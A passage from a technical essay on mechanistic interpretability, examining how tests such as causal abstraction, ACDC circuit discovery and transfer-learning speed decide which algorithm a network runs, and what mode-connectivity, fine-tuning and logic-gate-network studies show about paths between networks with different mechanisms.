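We can choose between a broad and a narrow description by comparing what each predicts. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem predicts how many frequencies both clocks and pizzas need as the modulus grows. It doesn't predict which sums will fail if a network loses all but one of its circles, but the pizza formula predicts failure on sums whose inputs are nearly opposite. A researcher studying the number of frequencies can therefore treat the two versions as one algorithm, but a researcher predicting how a damaged network will fail needs to tell them apart.

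## The view that the investigator's test sets the boundary

Whether the clock and the pizza count as one algorithm depends on what a researcher wants to predict, and one could treat every claim about a network's algorithm the same way. On this pragmatic view, "the network runs algorithm A" means that the network passes a stated test, on stated inputs, within a stated tolerance. Once an investigator fixes all three, every network on a path either passes or fails, so the boundary is sharp. Changing any of the three can move the boundary, as changing the tolerance did for the |x| network.

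On this view, labels are not robust at the boundary. Two nearly identical networks can fall on opposite sides of a pass mark, just as two students with nearly equal marks can get different grades. The harder problem is that researchers can choose from many tests, which often give different results.

### Causal abstraction

The most developed test is causal abstraction, which checks whether a network responds to internal changes as a given algorithm would. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) express many of the field's methods, including circuit analysis, in these terms and allow approximate matches.

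A puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees is a convenient example. It presents two pairs of objects and asks whether the pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a small hand-built network for this task, and a simplified version of it shows how the test works:

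1. Write down the algorithm as a high-level model with named variables. Here B₁ records whether the first pair matches, B₂ records whether the second pair does, and the answer is yes if B₁ and B₂ agree.
2. Choose a map from the network's states to those variables. The inputs x₁ to x₄ are 0 or 1, and four rectifiers compute relu(x₁ − x₂), relu(x₂ − x₁), relu(x₃ − x₄) and relu(x₄ − x₃). The first two are both zero only if the first pair matches, so together they stand for B₁. The other two stand for B₂. Later units subtract the sum of one couple from the sum of the other, and a result of zero means yes.
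3. Swap internal states between inputs. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), only the second pair matches, so the network answers no. On (0, 0, 0, 1), the first two rectifiers are both zero. Copying those two zeros into the first run should change B₁ to "match" and the answer to yes, and it does. This swap is an interchange intervention.
4. Repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs and count how often the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. This fraction is the interchange intervention accuracy.

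If L is the network, H the algorithm, τ the map and i a change to the network's internal state, a perfect match requires

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same state as translating the change and running the algorithm. The condition resembles topological conjugacy, except that the map can discard detail.

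Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. Geiger and colleagues describe a network, trained on the matching task, in which no set of units corresponded to B₁ or B₂. The variables appeared only after a rotation, which replaces a layer's activations with weighted sums of those activations. A method called distributed alignment search finds such rotations by gradient descent.

The match is also rarely perfect, so the investigator has to set a pass mark. Suppose it is 95% on a list of 1,000 swaps. As t changes along a path, individual answers flip, each changing the accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and the network starts or stops passing at exact values of t. A different list of 1,000 swaps would usually give different values.

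### Cut-offs in circuit discovery

Researchers can also look for the circuit behind a behaviour first and interpret it afterwards, instead of starting with an algorithm. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates the search with a program called ACDC, which treats the network as a graph whose edges carry numbers from one component to another. Working backwards from the output, ACDC tests each edge by replacing what it carries with its value on a corrupted input, which lacks whatever prompts the behaviour. It then measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the original network's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. If the replacement raises the divergence by less than a cut-off τ (unrelated to the map above), ACDC removes the edge permanently. The remaining edges form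 the circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tried this on a small transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions. With a cut-off of 0.095, ACDC kept 34 of the 1,377 edges. With a cut-off of 0.005 it kept 258, and the circuit now included attention head 1.2, which the researchers who first studied this behaviour by hand had considered helpful but not essential. The larger circuit reproduces the network's output better, with a divergence of 0.33 instead of 1.2, but the smaller one is much easier to understand, and the divergences don't determine which of the two is *the* circuit.

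The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model predicts "John" when given an unfinished sentence in which John and Mary visit a shop and Mary hands some milk to someone. With a cut-off of 0.0575, Conmy and colleagues recovered nine attention heads, all among the 26 that earlier researchers had found by hand. A lower cut-off of 0.00398 kept 443 edges, which involved some heads that work against the right answer and others that the manual study had not reported.

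ACDC's decisions also affect one another, because deleting one edge changes the effect of deleting the next. One flipped decision can therefore flip others, so two neighbouring networks on a path could get circuits that differ in many edges, even though the effect of any one fixed intervention changes smoothly. In one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments, the order in which ACDC tested the edges affected the result.

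Investigators have to make several other choices:

- **What replaces a deleted value.** *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses values from a corrupted prompt. With average values instead, two of its circuits for the Python task scored 0.00, although a third still scored 0.92. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that setting neurons to zero and giving them values from other inputs led to completely different verdicts on the same neurons.
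- **How to combine results across examples.** *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) changed this setting and the replacement method together. Of all the edges in either the new circuit or a typical one, only 8.6% were in both.
- **Which examples define the behaviour.** *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that swapping examples for others with the same meaning can change a circuit substantially, and proposes a method that guarantees some stability.

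### Several explanations of one network

Even when the investigator has fixed every choice, a test can accept several explanations of the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three units, had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Logic gates can compute XOR in many ways, such as "either, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

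Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in the network that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started with just two algorithms and looked for them in the network. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

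As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because they count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, so there are few ways to rule out an explanation. The number of explanations fell as networks had to compute more gates at once, but only up to about four gates. Even so, a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

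A stricter test can sometimes remove the ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Either unit alone reproduces the behaviour, and preferring the smallest circuit does not help because the two single-unit circuits are equally small. But if A is set to 0 while the input is 1, the full network still outputs 1 because of B, whereas the circuit containing only A outputs 0. Setting B to 0 rules out the circuit containing only B in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both units.

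Language models have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with few edges in common can be equally faithful to one behaviour. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and rarer when it was confident.

Different circuits can reflect the same mechanism, however. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five language models copy a token from earlier in a sequence. In each model, they ran ACDC separately on common and rare tokens, three times for each of five conditions, and got 75 circuits in total. Edges found with one group of tokens also worked for the others, even though the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions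 achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and their method detected the difference.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found the opposite for its own circuits. When it varied the analysis in ways that researchers could reasonably defend, the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test whether two circuits do the same job, since counting shared edges isn't enough to tell.

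### Maps that can fit anything

Causal abstraction has a more basic difficulty, because the investigator also has to choose which maps to allow. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer has, for each possible output, a state that leads to it, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables.

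Roughly, the proof works because each state still identifies the input that produced it. A complicated enough map can recover that input and calculate what the algorithm's variables should be. After a swap, it can select a network state that leads to the predicted answer, so the map performs the computation that the investigator attributes to the network.

This can happen in practice too. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like the one about John and Mary, and an algorithm that first finds the repeated name and then outputs the other. With a flexible non-linear map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With a linear map, this accuracy followed the model's performance during training more closely.

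The flexible maps passed the test on sentences outside the training set. But when Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, accuracy was low. A test on new examples is therefore informative only if they differ enough from the training examples.

Geiger and colleagues reply that the theorem concerns what it takes to implement an algorithm, and that an implementation need not be a good explanation. They imagine a circuit for the matching task that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and also compares the first pair but never uses the result. The answer and the unused result together determine whether the second pair matches, so under a suitable map the circuit implements the algorithm with two comparisons. But changing B₁ in this circuit means rewriting the rule that produces the answer, so few people would say that the circuit works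 by making two comparisons.

Most researchers allow only linear maps. This excludes the extreme cases, but it may miss variables that a network stores in a non-linear form, and it does not exclude every false match. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps combine causally unrelated features into one that behaves like the variable an investigator is looking for. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement under interventions does not reveal where the network represents each variable. That requires a further condition that assigns each variable its own part of the network.

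### Learning speed as a test

Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, identify a network's algorithm by how quickly it learns related tasks, rather than by looking for parts. They trained 100 small networks on Morrison's example of 2x + 2, which a network could compute as 2·x + 2 or as 2·(x + 1).

The two algorithms make different changes easy. Replacing the first 2 with a 4 in 2·x + 2 gives 4x + 2, while reaching 4x + 4 takes a second change. The same replacement in 2·(x + 1) gives 4x + 4, and reaching 4x + 2 takes a second change. Morrison and colleagues therefore trained copies of each network on 4x + 2 and on 4x + 4, and on five similar pairs with larger numbers. They counted a network as faster on one task if its loss on that task was lower for more than 60% of training batches. They labeled a network with an algorithm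 if at least five of the six pairs indicated that algorithm.

By this test, 13 networks used 2·x + 2, 54 used 2·(x + 1) and 33 got no label. The usual methods did not distinguish these groups. For example, both 2x and x + 1 could be read perfectly from every hidden layer, which is unsurprising because each is a linear function of the input.

If each pair were a coin toss, a network would get a label 21.9% of the time, so 67 labels in 100 is far more than chance. But the six pairs are very similar, so if 4x + 4 is easier for a network, 8x + 8 probably is too. The result therefore shows that the networks have consistent preferences, though it is weaker evidence that those preferences come from the two algorithms.

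The label can also change while the weights stay the same. Morrison and colleagues built a tiny network that multiplies its input by 2 and then adds 2. Under ordinary gradient descent, it learned 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, so its label under the test was 2·x + 2. They then added a penalty for differences between the network's weights, which favours 4x + 4 because its two numbers are equal. The same network now learned 4x + 4 faster, so its label became 2·(x + 1).

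Morrison and colleagues leave open whether this is an error or whether a network's algorithm really depends on its learning rule. The second option fits Furman's "effective program", which also depends on how a network responds to further training. But it is an odd way to describe a network that will never be trained again. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't assign an algorithm to a network that can't learn. The test also uses cut-offs, at 60% of batches and five pairs out of six, so it still needs a tolerance.

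### Convention and prediction

Even if investigators choose the tests, mechanisms are only partly a matter of convention. An investigator chooses the cut-off for including a part in a circuit, but how much the network's output changes when that part is removed in a given way is a fact about the network. Two investigators with different cut-offs can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether head 1.2 belongs to a circuit.

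Some tests are better than others at predicting what a network will do next, so the choice of test isn't arbitrary either. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who solves the matching puzzle with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, the child should also succeed with arrows that point up or down. An explanation that relied on a contrived map would give no reason to expect this.

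In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model's answers would be correct on tasks that included manipulating symbols and recalling facts. One of their methods checks whether the model's internal variables play the role that the proposed algorithm gives them. This method and a related one predicted correctness on unfamiliar kinds of input better than methods based on features with no known causal role. This is good evidence that causal tests detect something that a merely convenient description would miss.

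Prediction still can't determine the whole boundary. Labels based on a pass mark of 94% will usually predict about as well as labels based on 95%, so the choice between them is a convention. When two algorithms give the same answer to every possible input, as in the |x| network, new inputs can't separate them. Investigators then have to predict something else, such as the effect of removing a part or the speed of further learning, and these predictions can favour different labels. Which prediction matters depends on whether someone plans to repair the network, retrain it or just use it.

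Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept several explanations of a network if each one helps to predict or control it. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Accepting several explanations is reasonable when they agree about everything that matters for the purpose. It is less reassuring for a safety audit, where one accepted explanation might imply that the network will behave well on untested inputs and another might imply that it will not.

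### What a report of a mechanism should include

*Explanation Multiplicity* describes a case in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third found that both were partly correct but could not be compared. It calls for auditing standards. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing only the edges that a method selected, because keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They also recommend repeating the search, keeping the edges that most runs select, and testing each circuit on inputs other than those used to find it.

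Together with the other results, this suggests that a careful report should state:

- the behaviour, the inputs used to find the mechanism and the different inputs used to test it
- the algorithm, the rival algorithms tested and how well each one did
- the kind of map allowed, and the score that the same kind of map gets on a network with random weights
- what replaced the values of removed parts, and whether another replacement gives the same result
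- the score and the cut-off, with results for several nearby cut-offs
- how much the result varied when the researchers repeated the search
- at least one prediction that a rival explanation would get wrong.

For a path between two networks, the report should give a range of boundaries instead of a single value of t, because different reasonable cut-offs may put the boundary in different places. For the Python circuit, it would note that ACDC leaves out head 1.2 at a cut-off of 0.095 and includes it at 0.005. Readers could then decide whether an effect of that size matters, which they couldn't do if they were told only that the head is or isn't part of the mechanism.

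## Evidence from paths between trained networks

The proposed answers to the representation problem rest on different assumptions about what lies between two algorithms. If running an algorithm is a matter of degree, some working networks should rely partly on one algorithm and partly on another, but if learning separates the algorithms, such networks may be rare or may not work. The paths for the |x| network, the two multipliers and the pizza and clock scores can't show which assumption is right, because all three are mathematical constructions. But researchers have also looked for paths between networks trained in the ordinary way, and a few have measured how behaviour changes along them.

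### Low-loss paths

The simplest path between two networks with the same architecture is a straight line. If w₀ and w₁ are their weight settings, the network at t has the weights

w(t) = (1 − t)·w₀ + t·w₁.

Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, define the loss barrier as the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds a weighted average of the losses at its ends:

B = max over t of [L(w(t)) − ((1 − t)·L(w₀) + t·L(w₁))].

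Suppose two networks that sort images into ten classes each have a loss of 0.1, and the loss along the path between them peaks at 2.3. The barrier is then 2.2. The network at the peak does no better than one that gives every class the same probability, which has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3.

A straight line between two independently trained networks usually crosses a large loss barrier. In 2018, teams led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler independently found simple curves that connect such networks while keeping both training loss and test error nearly constant. Researchers call this mode connectivity, where a mode is a low-loss solution.

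Finding such a curve takes some extra training. The simplest version has one adjustable weight setting, m, and follows

w(t) = (1 − t)²·w₀ + 2t(1 − t)·m + t²·w₁,

which starts at w₀, bends towards m and ends at w₁. The researcher repeatedly picks a random t, measures the loss of the network there, and moves m by gradient descent to reduce that loss. Calatrava, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *SAM-on-the-Curve*, use two adjustable settings instead of one. They also compare ordinary curves with curves that they trained to have low loss in their surroundings too. For one image classifier, the variance of the loss along the curve fell from 0.056 to 0.0021. On badly blurred images, networks halfway along the new curves were up to 6 percentage points more accurate than those halfway along the ordinary ones.

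So two low-loss paths can pass through networks that behave differently on unusual inputs. Asking at what value of t the algorithm changes therefore makes sense only for a chosen path.

Spare capacity partly explains mode connectivity. *Position*, a 2026 paper about treating weights as data, cites proofs that paths without loss barriers connect rectifier networks that tolerate noise or the removal of some units. It also cites proofs that paths of near-zero loss connect sufficiently wide networks trained by gradient descent. The multiplier path also relied on spare capacity.

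### Matching the units first

The straight line between two networks can have a barrier even if both run the same algorithm. For example, the two-rectifier version of the |x| network has incoming weights of 1 and −1. Swapping the rectifiers changes the weights to −1 and 1 but keeps the same function and mechanism. A fraction t of the way along the straight line between these two settings, the output is |1 − 2t|·|x|. At t = 0.5 both weights are zero, and so is the output for every x. The loss peaks there, so the peak of a barrier needn't be a boundary between algorithms.

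This freedom to reorder units is called permutation symmetry. A layer of 100 units has 100! possible orders, a 158-digit number, so two training runs will almost never produce the same one. Researchers therefore match the units before interpolating linearly between the networks. Jordan and colleagues run both networks on the same images, then use an algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of units with the highest total correlation between activations.

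In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that matching would remove the barrier between almost any two sufficiently wide networks trained on the same task. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues then achieved this for some wide image classifiers. But large barriers remained for standard deep networks, and Jordan and colleagues identified one cause. Matched units typically have a correlation of only about 0.4. The average of two units with equal variance and correlation r has (1 + r)/2 times that variance, or 0.7 times here. This loss of variance builds up from layer to layer. In an averaged 35-layer network, activations near the output hardly varied between inputs, so its output barely depended on the input.

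Rescaling the activations to their normal range reduced the barrier for ResNet50, a large image classifier, from 76 to 20 percentage points of accuracy. Much of the original barrier was therefore a side effect of averaging weights and was weak evidence about whether the two networks' algorithms were compatible.

Transformers have further symmetries. For example, one can rotate the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, as long as every layer that reads from it or writes to it makes the matching change. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses several such symmetries to reduce barriers. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extend the approach by adjusting both networks at once, choosing the changes that most reduce the loss on the line between them. None of these changes affects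 what the networks at the ends compute. The barriers were:

| Networks | No matching | Matching by weights | Li and Shen's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large image transformers | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia language models, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia language models, 1 billion weights | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

The large image transformers kept an accuracy above 69% along the whole line. For another language model, OLMo-7B, the barrier stayed much higher. Li and Shen suggest that training data, starting weights or the course of training may be responsible. A better search might also find a lower barrier, so a barrier that remains after matching is only provisional evidence that two networks are incompatible.

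These results show that many pairs of independently trained networks have usable networks between them, but Li and Shen measured only loss and accuracy, so we can't tell whether any of the pairs run different algorithms. To find out what happens between two algorithms, researchers need networks that they know run different ones.

### Image classifiers with planted cues

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) made such networks by adding cues to images. In their main experiment, they added a small box to photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, and the position of the box indicated the class. A network trained on these images learns to use the box's position, while one trained on the original photographs has to recognise the object.

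Their definition of a mechanism concerns the features of the input that a network uses. They assume that independent factors, such as the object and the box, generate each image. A network is invariant to a factor if its loss stays the same when that factor takes random values:

L(original images) = average of L(images with the factor set at random).

Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same factors. This definition makes mechanisms easy to test, but it is coarser than the one used in most interpretability research. The two ways of computing |x| count as similar because they respond identically to every input, and so would two different circuits for recognising the same object. In practice, the definition also needs a tolerance, since measured loss always changes at least slightly.

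Berfin Şimşek and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for certain smooth activation functions, all the parameter settings with zero loss on a dataset form one connected set if every layer has at least one unit more than the minimum needed. Lubana and colleagues point out that the proof makes no assumption about which features the networks use. A zero-loss path therefore connects two such networks that both fit the data perfectly, even if one relies on the box and the other on the object. The path is guaranteed to have zero loss only on that dataset, not on altered versions of it.

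The experiments agreed with this. Straight lines between the box network and the object network crossed loss barriers, even after the units were matched, but quadratic curves with low loss were easy to find. Lubana and colleagues then tested the networks along these curves on altered images. Moving the box to a random position greatly reduced accuracy at the box end but made no difference at the object end. The features that the networks relied on therefore changed along the curve, even though performance on the images used to find it stayed high.

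This is good evidence that networks between two mechanisms can work. It doesn't show how gradually the mechanism changes, because the conclusions are about whether accuracy survives along the curve, not how steeply it falls. The average loss on altered images has to vary continuously, but the change could be spread over most of the curve or confined to a small part of it.

A simpler case shows what a gradual change looks like. Lubana and colleagues note that a straight line can join any two solutions of a linear problem, whatever features they use. Suppose the training data contain two copies of the right answer, x₁ and x₂, and the network outputs

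(1 − t)·x₁ + t·x₂.

The network's output is correct for every t. Increasing x₂ alone by 1 makes the output too large by t, so the network's reliance on x₂ rises steadily from none at t = 0 to complete at t = 1. Under the exact definition of similarity, the network is invariant to x₂ only at t = 0 and to x₁ only at t = 1, and every network in between belongs to a third type. Classifying the two multipliers by degeneracy divided them in the same unhelpful way.

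A barrier on the straight line between two networks may still be evidence that their mechanisms differ. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if a barrier remains after accounting for all the architecture's symmetries, the networks must be mechanistically dissimilar. They also show how dissimilar mechanisms can cause a barrier in a simple network that outputs the average of one layer of rectifiers. If a rectifier is on for a given input at one end of the line and off at the other, its output bends upwards somewhere in between. No other rectifier can bend the total back down, because all of them have the same positive outgoing weight. The network's answers can therefore stay right along the whole line only if, for each training input, the same rectifiers are on at both ends. Cues of different complexity require different patterns of active rectifiers, so reordering the rectifiers can't remove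 the barrier. But this proof depends on all the outgoing weights being positive, which isn't true of ordinary networks.

### Text classifiers with different strategies

Networks can also end up with different strategies without any planted cues. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied copies of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in the order of their fine-tuning data and the starting weights of their last layer. The main task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies did well on ordinary test sentences, but some did much worse on trick questions. For example, "The dog was scared by the cat" doesn't follow from "The dog scared the cat", but a network that only checks for shared words may answer that it does.

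Juneja and colleagues drew straight lines among the five copies that did best on these questions and the five that did worst. Lines within each group had little or no barrier, while lines between the groups tended to have large ones. When they sorted a larger collection of copies by the barriers between them, two clusters appeared. Networks in one cluster used rules based on sentence structure, and those in the other treated sentences as unordered sets of words. Two clusters also appeared among networks that judged whether two questions mean the same thing. Mismatched units don't explain the barriers, because the matching algorithm left every unit where it was, although a better match might exist.

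These results support the view that learning separates the algorithms. The copies started from the same pretrained network and used the same training set, but split into groups that behaved differently. During training, copies near the middle of a cluster moved further in, while copies of the weaker kind near the edge sometimes drifted towards the other cluster. Image classifiers seem to split less often. Juneja and colleagues report that earlier work on them overwhelmingly found a single region once the units were matched, so how well learning separates networks probably depends on the task.

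In a footnote, Juneja and colleagues also describe the link between cluster and behaviour as continuous. They report that members of the better cluster near its edge behave a little more like members of the other cluster. This fits the view that networks follow a strategy to a degree. The study measured only behaviour, so it can't show whether a copy near the edge contains parts of two mechanisms or one mechanism that works less well.

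A path that crosses a barrier also can't show how one strategy turns into the other, because the networks on the barrier are worse at the task overall. Their wrong answers to trick questions may come from this poorer performance rather than from relying on shared words.

A barrier separates these groups in practice, since averaging the weights of two copies from different clusters may produce a bad network. But it isn't the boundary that the representation problem requires. Barriers can have any height, so an investigator has to choose how high one must be to separate two networks. And even when there is a barrier on the straight line between two networks, a curve can avoid it, as the curves between the box and object networks do.

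### From a convolutional to a fully connected network

In a convolutional network, each unit receives input from a small patch of the image, and units with different patches share the same weights. A fully connected network has neither restriction. It can compute exactly what a convolutional network computes if the weights outside each unit's patch are zero and the weights inside repeat from patch to patch, so both kinds of network are points in the same weight space. In *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) used this to convert one kind into the other.

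Researchers trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to an accuracy of about 72%, saving copies along the way. They converted each copy into an equivalent fully connected network and kept training it without the convolutional restrictions. Copies converted after about 20 passes through the data ended up more accurate than the finished convolutional network. An ordinary fully connected network trained from scratch never got above 58%.

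The converted networks had added a second method to the first. Their new weights, outside the patches, formed silhouettes of whole objects, which suggests that the units were comparing each image with templates. When d'Ascoli and colleagues removed the weights inside the patches, the templates were useless by themselves, but the two sets of weights together did better than the convolutional part alone. Ordinary training had produced hybrid networks that outperformed the pure convolutional networks they came from. These hybrids contradict a strict version of the view that learning separates the algorithms.

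d'Ascoli and colleagues also followed the straight line from the finished convolutional network to each converted one. The weights outside the patches start at zero and grow in proportion to t, so the templates fade in steadily. For all but the latest conversions, the training loss had a barrier. The test accuracy, surprisingly, was higher between the two networks than at either end. Whether the networks on a path are usable can therefore depend on which data one uses to judge them. Nobody measured how much each method contributed to the answers along this line. An exact boundary does exist at t = 0, the only point where the network is strictly convolutional, but almost nothing about its behaviour changes there.

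This path stops short of an ordinary fully connected network. By overall size, the weights outside the patches made up at most 8% of a converted network, compared with about 97% of a fully connected network trained from scratch. d'Ascoli and colleagues suggest that a network stops behaving like a convolutional one beyond a critical distance. Their comparison has no networks between 8% and 97%, so it can't show whether the change across that range is abrupt.

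### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning provides another kind of path, since it changes a trained network's weights in small steps to fit new data. This may replace the network's old mechanism or only adjust it.

Lubana and colleagues tested this with the boxes. They trained networks on images of which 60% to 90% contained the box, and then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without it. With a small learning rate (the size of each training step), the networks kept relying on the box. When the picture was unrelated to the box, about 90% of their answers still followed the box. With a learning rate ten times larger, the result depended on the earlier training:

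| Images with a box in the first training | Accuracy without a box | Accuracy with a misplaced box | Answers that follow the box when the picture is unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| 70% | 75.8% | 27.7% | 78.6% |
| 80% | 71.3% | 37.6% | 63.6% |
| 90% | 67.2% | 49.6% | 46.6% |

A test using only images without boxes would have ranked the networks from the 60% and 70% rows highest, although they were the most easily misled. The steady change down the table is consistent with mechanisms coming in degrees but doesn't establish it, because each figure is an average over three training runs. An intermediate value could come from networks that each rely partly on the box, or from a mixture of networks that rely on it and networks that don't.

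Lubana and colleagues also found a way to replace the mechanism more thoroughly. Their method fine-tunes a network while creating a barrier on the straight line back to the original and encouraging similar activations for images with and without the box. After the first training with 60% of boxes, accuracy with a misplaced box rose to 73.4%, and only 8.75% of answers followed the box on unrelated pictures, about the rate expected by chance. On a harder dataset with 100 classes, leaving out the barrier raised that share from 14.6% to 81.6%, which supports a practical link between barriers and mechanisms. However, the barrier alone doesn't determine the new mechanism. Without the activation-matching part of the method, some networks learned to avoid the answer that the cue indicated, so they still depended on it.

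In language models, the size of the change depends on the kind of further training. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared base models, which only predict text, with versions trained to follow instructions. In four models with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights, the loss on ordinary text changed smoothly along the straight line between the two versions, with no barrier. The models' units also stayed in place. Shuffling the units in one layer of a base model doesn't affect its function, but when Wang did this, the similarity between its weights and those of the instruction-following version fell from almost 1 to 0.002.

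The results were different for models that had gone through much more training on code or mathematics. On the straight lines between these models and their base model, the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 above its value at the specialised end. A rise of 6.7 means that the typical probability given to the correct next token fell by a factor of about 800. A smaller instruction-following model, Llama-3.2-1B, also had a rise of about 2.7. Yet training turned the base model into each specialised model in small steps, and the models at those steps presumably worked. If so, the training run is a usable path between the two networks, even though some models on the straight line between them are almost useless.

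Wang measured loss, not mechanisms, so the smooth lines could hide changes like those in the box networks. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) examines mechanisms by extracting circuits from a language model at successive checkpoints during fine-tuning, on tasks such as addition and subtraction, and counting the parts and connections that change between checkpoints. It finds circuits that reproduce most of the model's behaviour both before and after fine-tuning, even though its performance differs greatly.

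Each circuit contains the top 5% of the network's connections by importance. As with ACDC, a slight change in importance near the cut-off can add or remove a connection, so counting changed connections can make a gradual change look like a series of replacements.

The same caution applies to claims that fine-tuning creates a mechanism from nothing. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) tries to predict the circuit that Mistral-7B, a language model, will use after fine-tuning on sentences like the one about John and Mary. It fine-tunes the model briefly, scales up the resulting weight change, and looks for a circuit in the extrapolated network. The predicted circuit has more intermediate parts than the current one, and the paper describes the new mechanisms as "fundamentally absent" from the current weights. But the extrapolation moves the weights in a straight line, and the effect of any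 fixed intervention varies continuously along it. Unless the new parts have exactly no effect at the start, "absent" means their effect is too small for the circuit search to include them.

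## Evidence from networks rounded to discrete programs

Training should leave networks close to discrete programs if learning separates the algorithms, but it may leave some networks far from any program if running an algorithm is a matter of degree. This distance is hard to measure in an ordinary network because nobody knows which programs to measure it from. But some researchers build networks in which each part has a fixed list of possible operations. During training, each part uses a continuous mixture of its operations. Afterwards, the researchers keep only one operation for each part and can compare the network before and after this rounding.

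### Networks of logic gates

A logic gate turns two bits into one. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, and OR gives 1 if at least one is. There are 16 possible gates, because each of the four pairs of input bits can give either 0 or 1.

Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, made networks of such gates continuous so that gradient descent could train them. They let the values passing between units be any number from 0 to 1. If two independent events have probabilities a and b, AND becomes ab, the probability that both happen, and OR becomes a + b − ab, the probability that at least one happens. Each unit outputs a weighted average of the results of all 16 gates, with positive weights that add up to 1. As with the noisy Turing machine codes, the ordinary programs are at the corners of a continuous space. The wiring is random and stays fixed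 while training adjusts the weights. After training, each unit keeps only the gate with the largest weight, which makes the network an ordinary digital circuit.

Consider a unit that mixes only AND and OR. Its output changes very little as the weights pass 0.5, but the rounded gate changes completely:

| Weights | Output for 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Rounded gate | Its output for 00, 01, 10, 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
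| 0.51 AND, 0.49 OR | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1 | AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 0.49 AND, 0.51 OR | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1 | OR | 0, 1, 1, 1 |

The two mixtures never differ by more than 0.02, but the two rounded gates give opposite answers for half of the inputs. Rounding therefore gives every unit a label, apart from exact ties, but near 0.5 a small change can flip the label. Rounding also changes the outputs most there, moving two of them by almost 0.5.

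The boundary also depends on how one writes the mixture. AND and OR add up to a + b, so the first unit's output is

0.51·ab + 0.49·(a + b − ab) = 0.49·a + 0.49·b + 0.02·ab.

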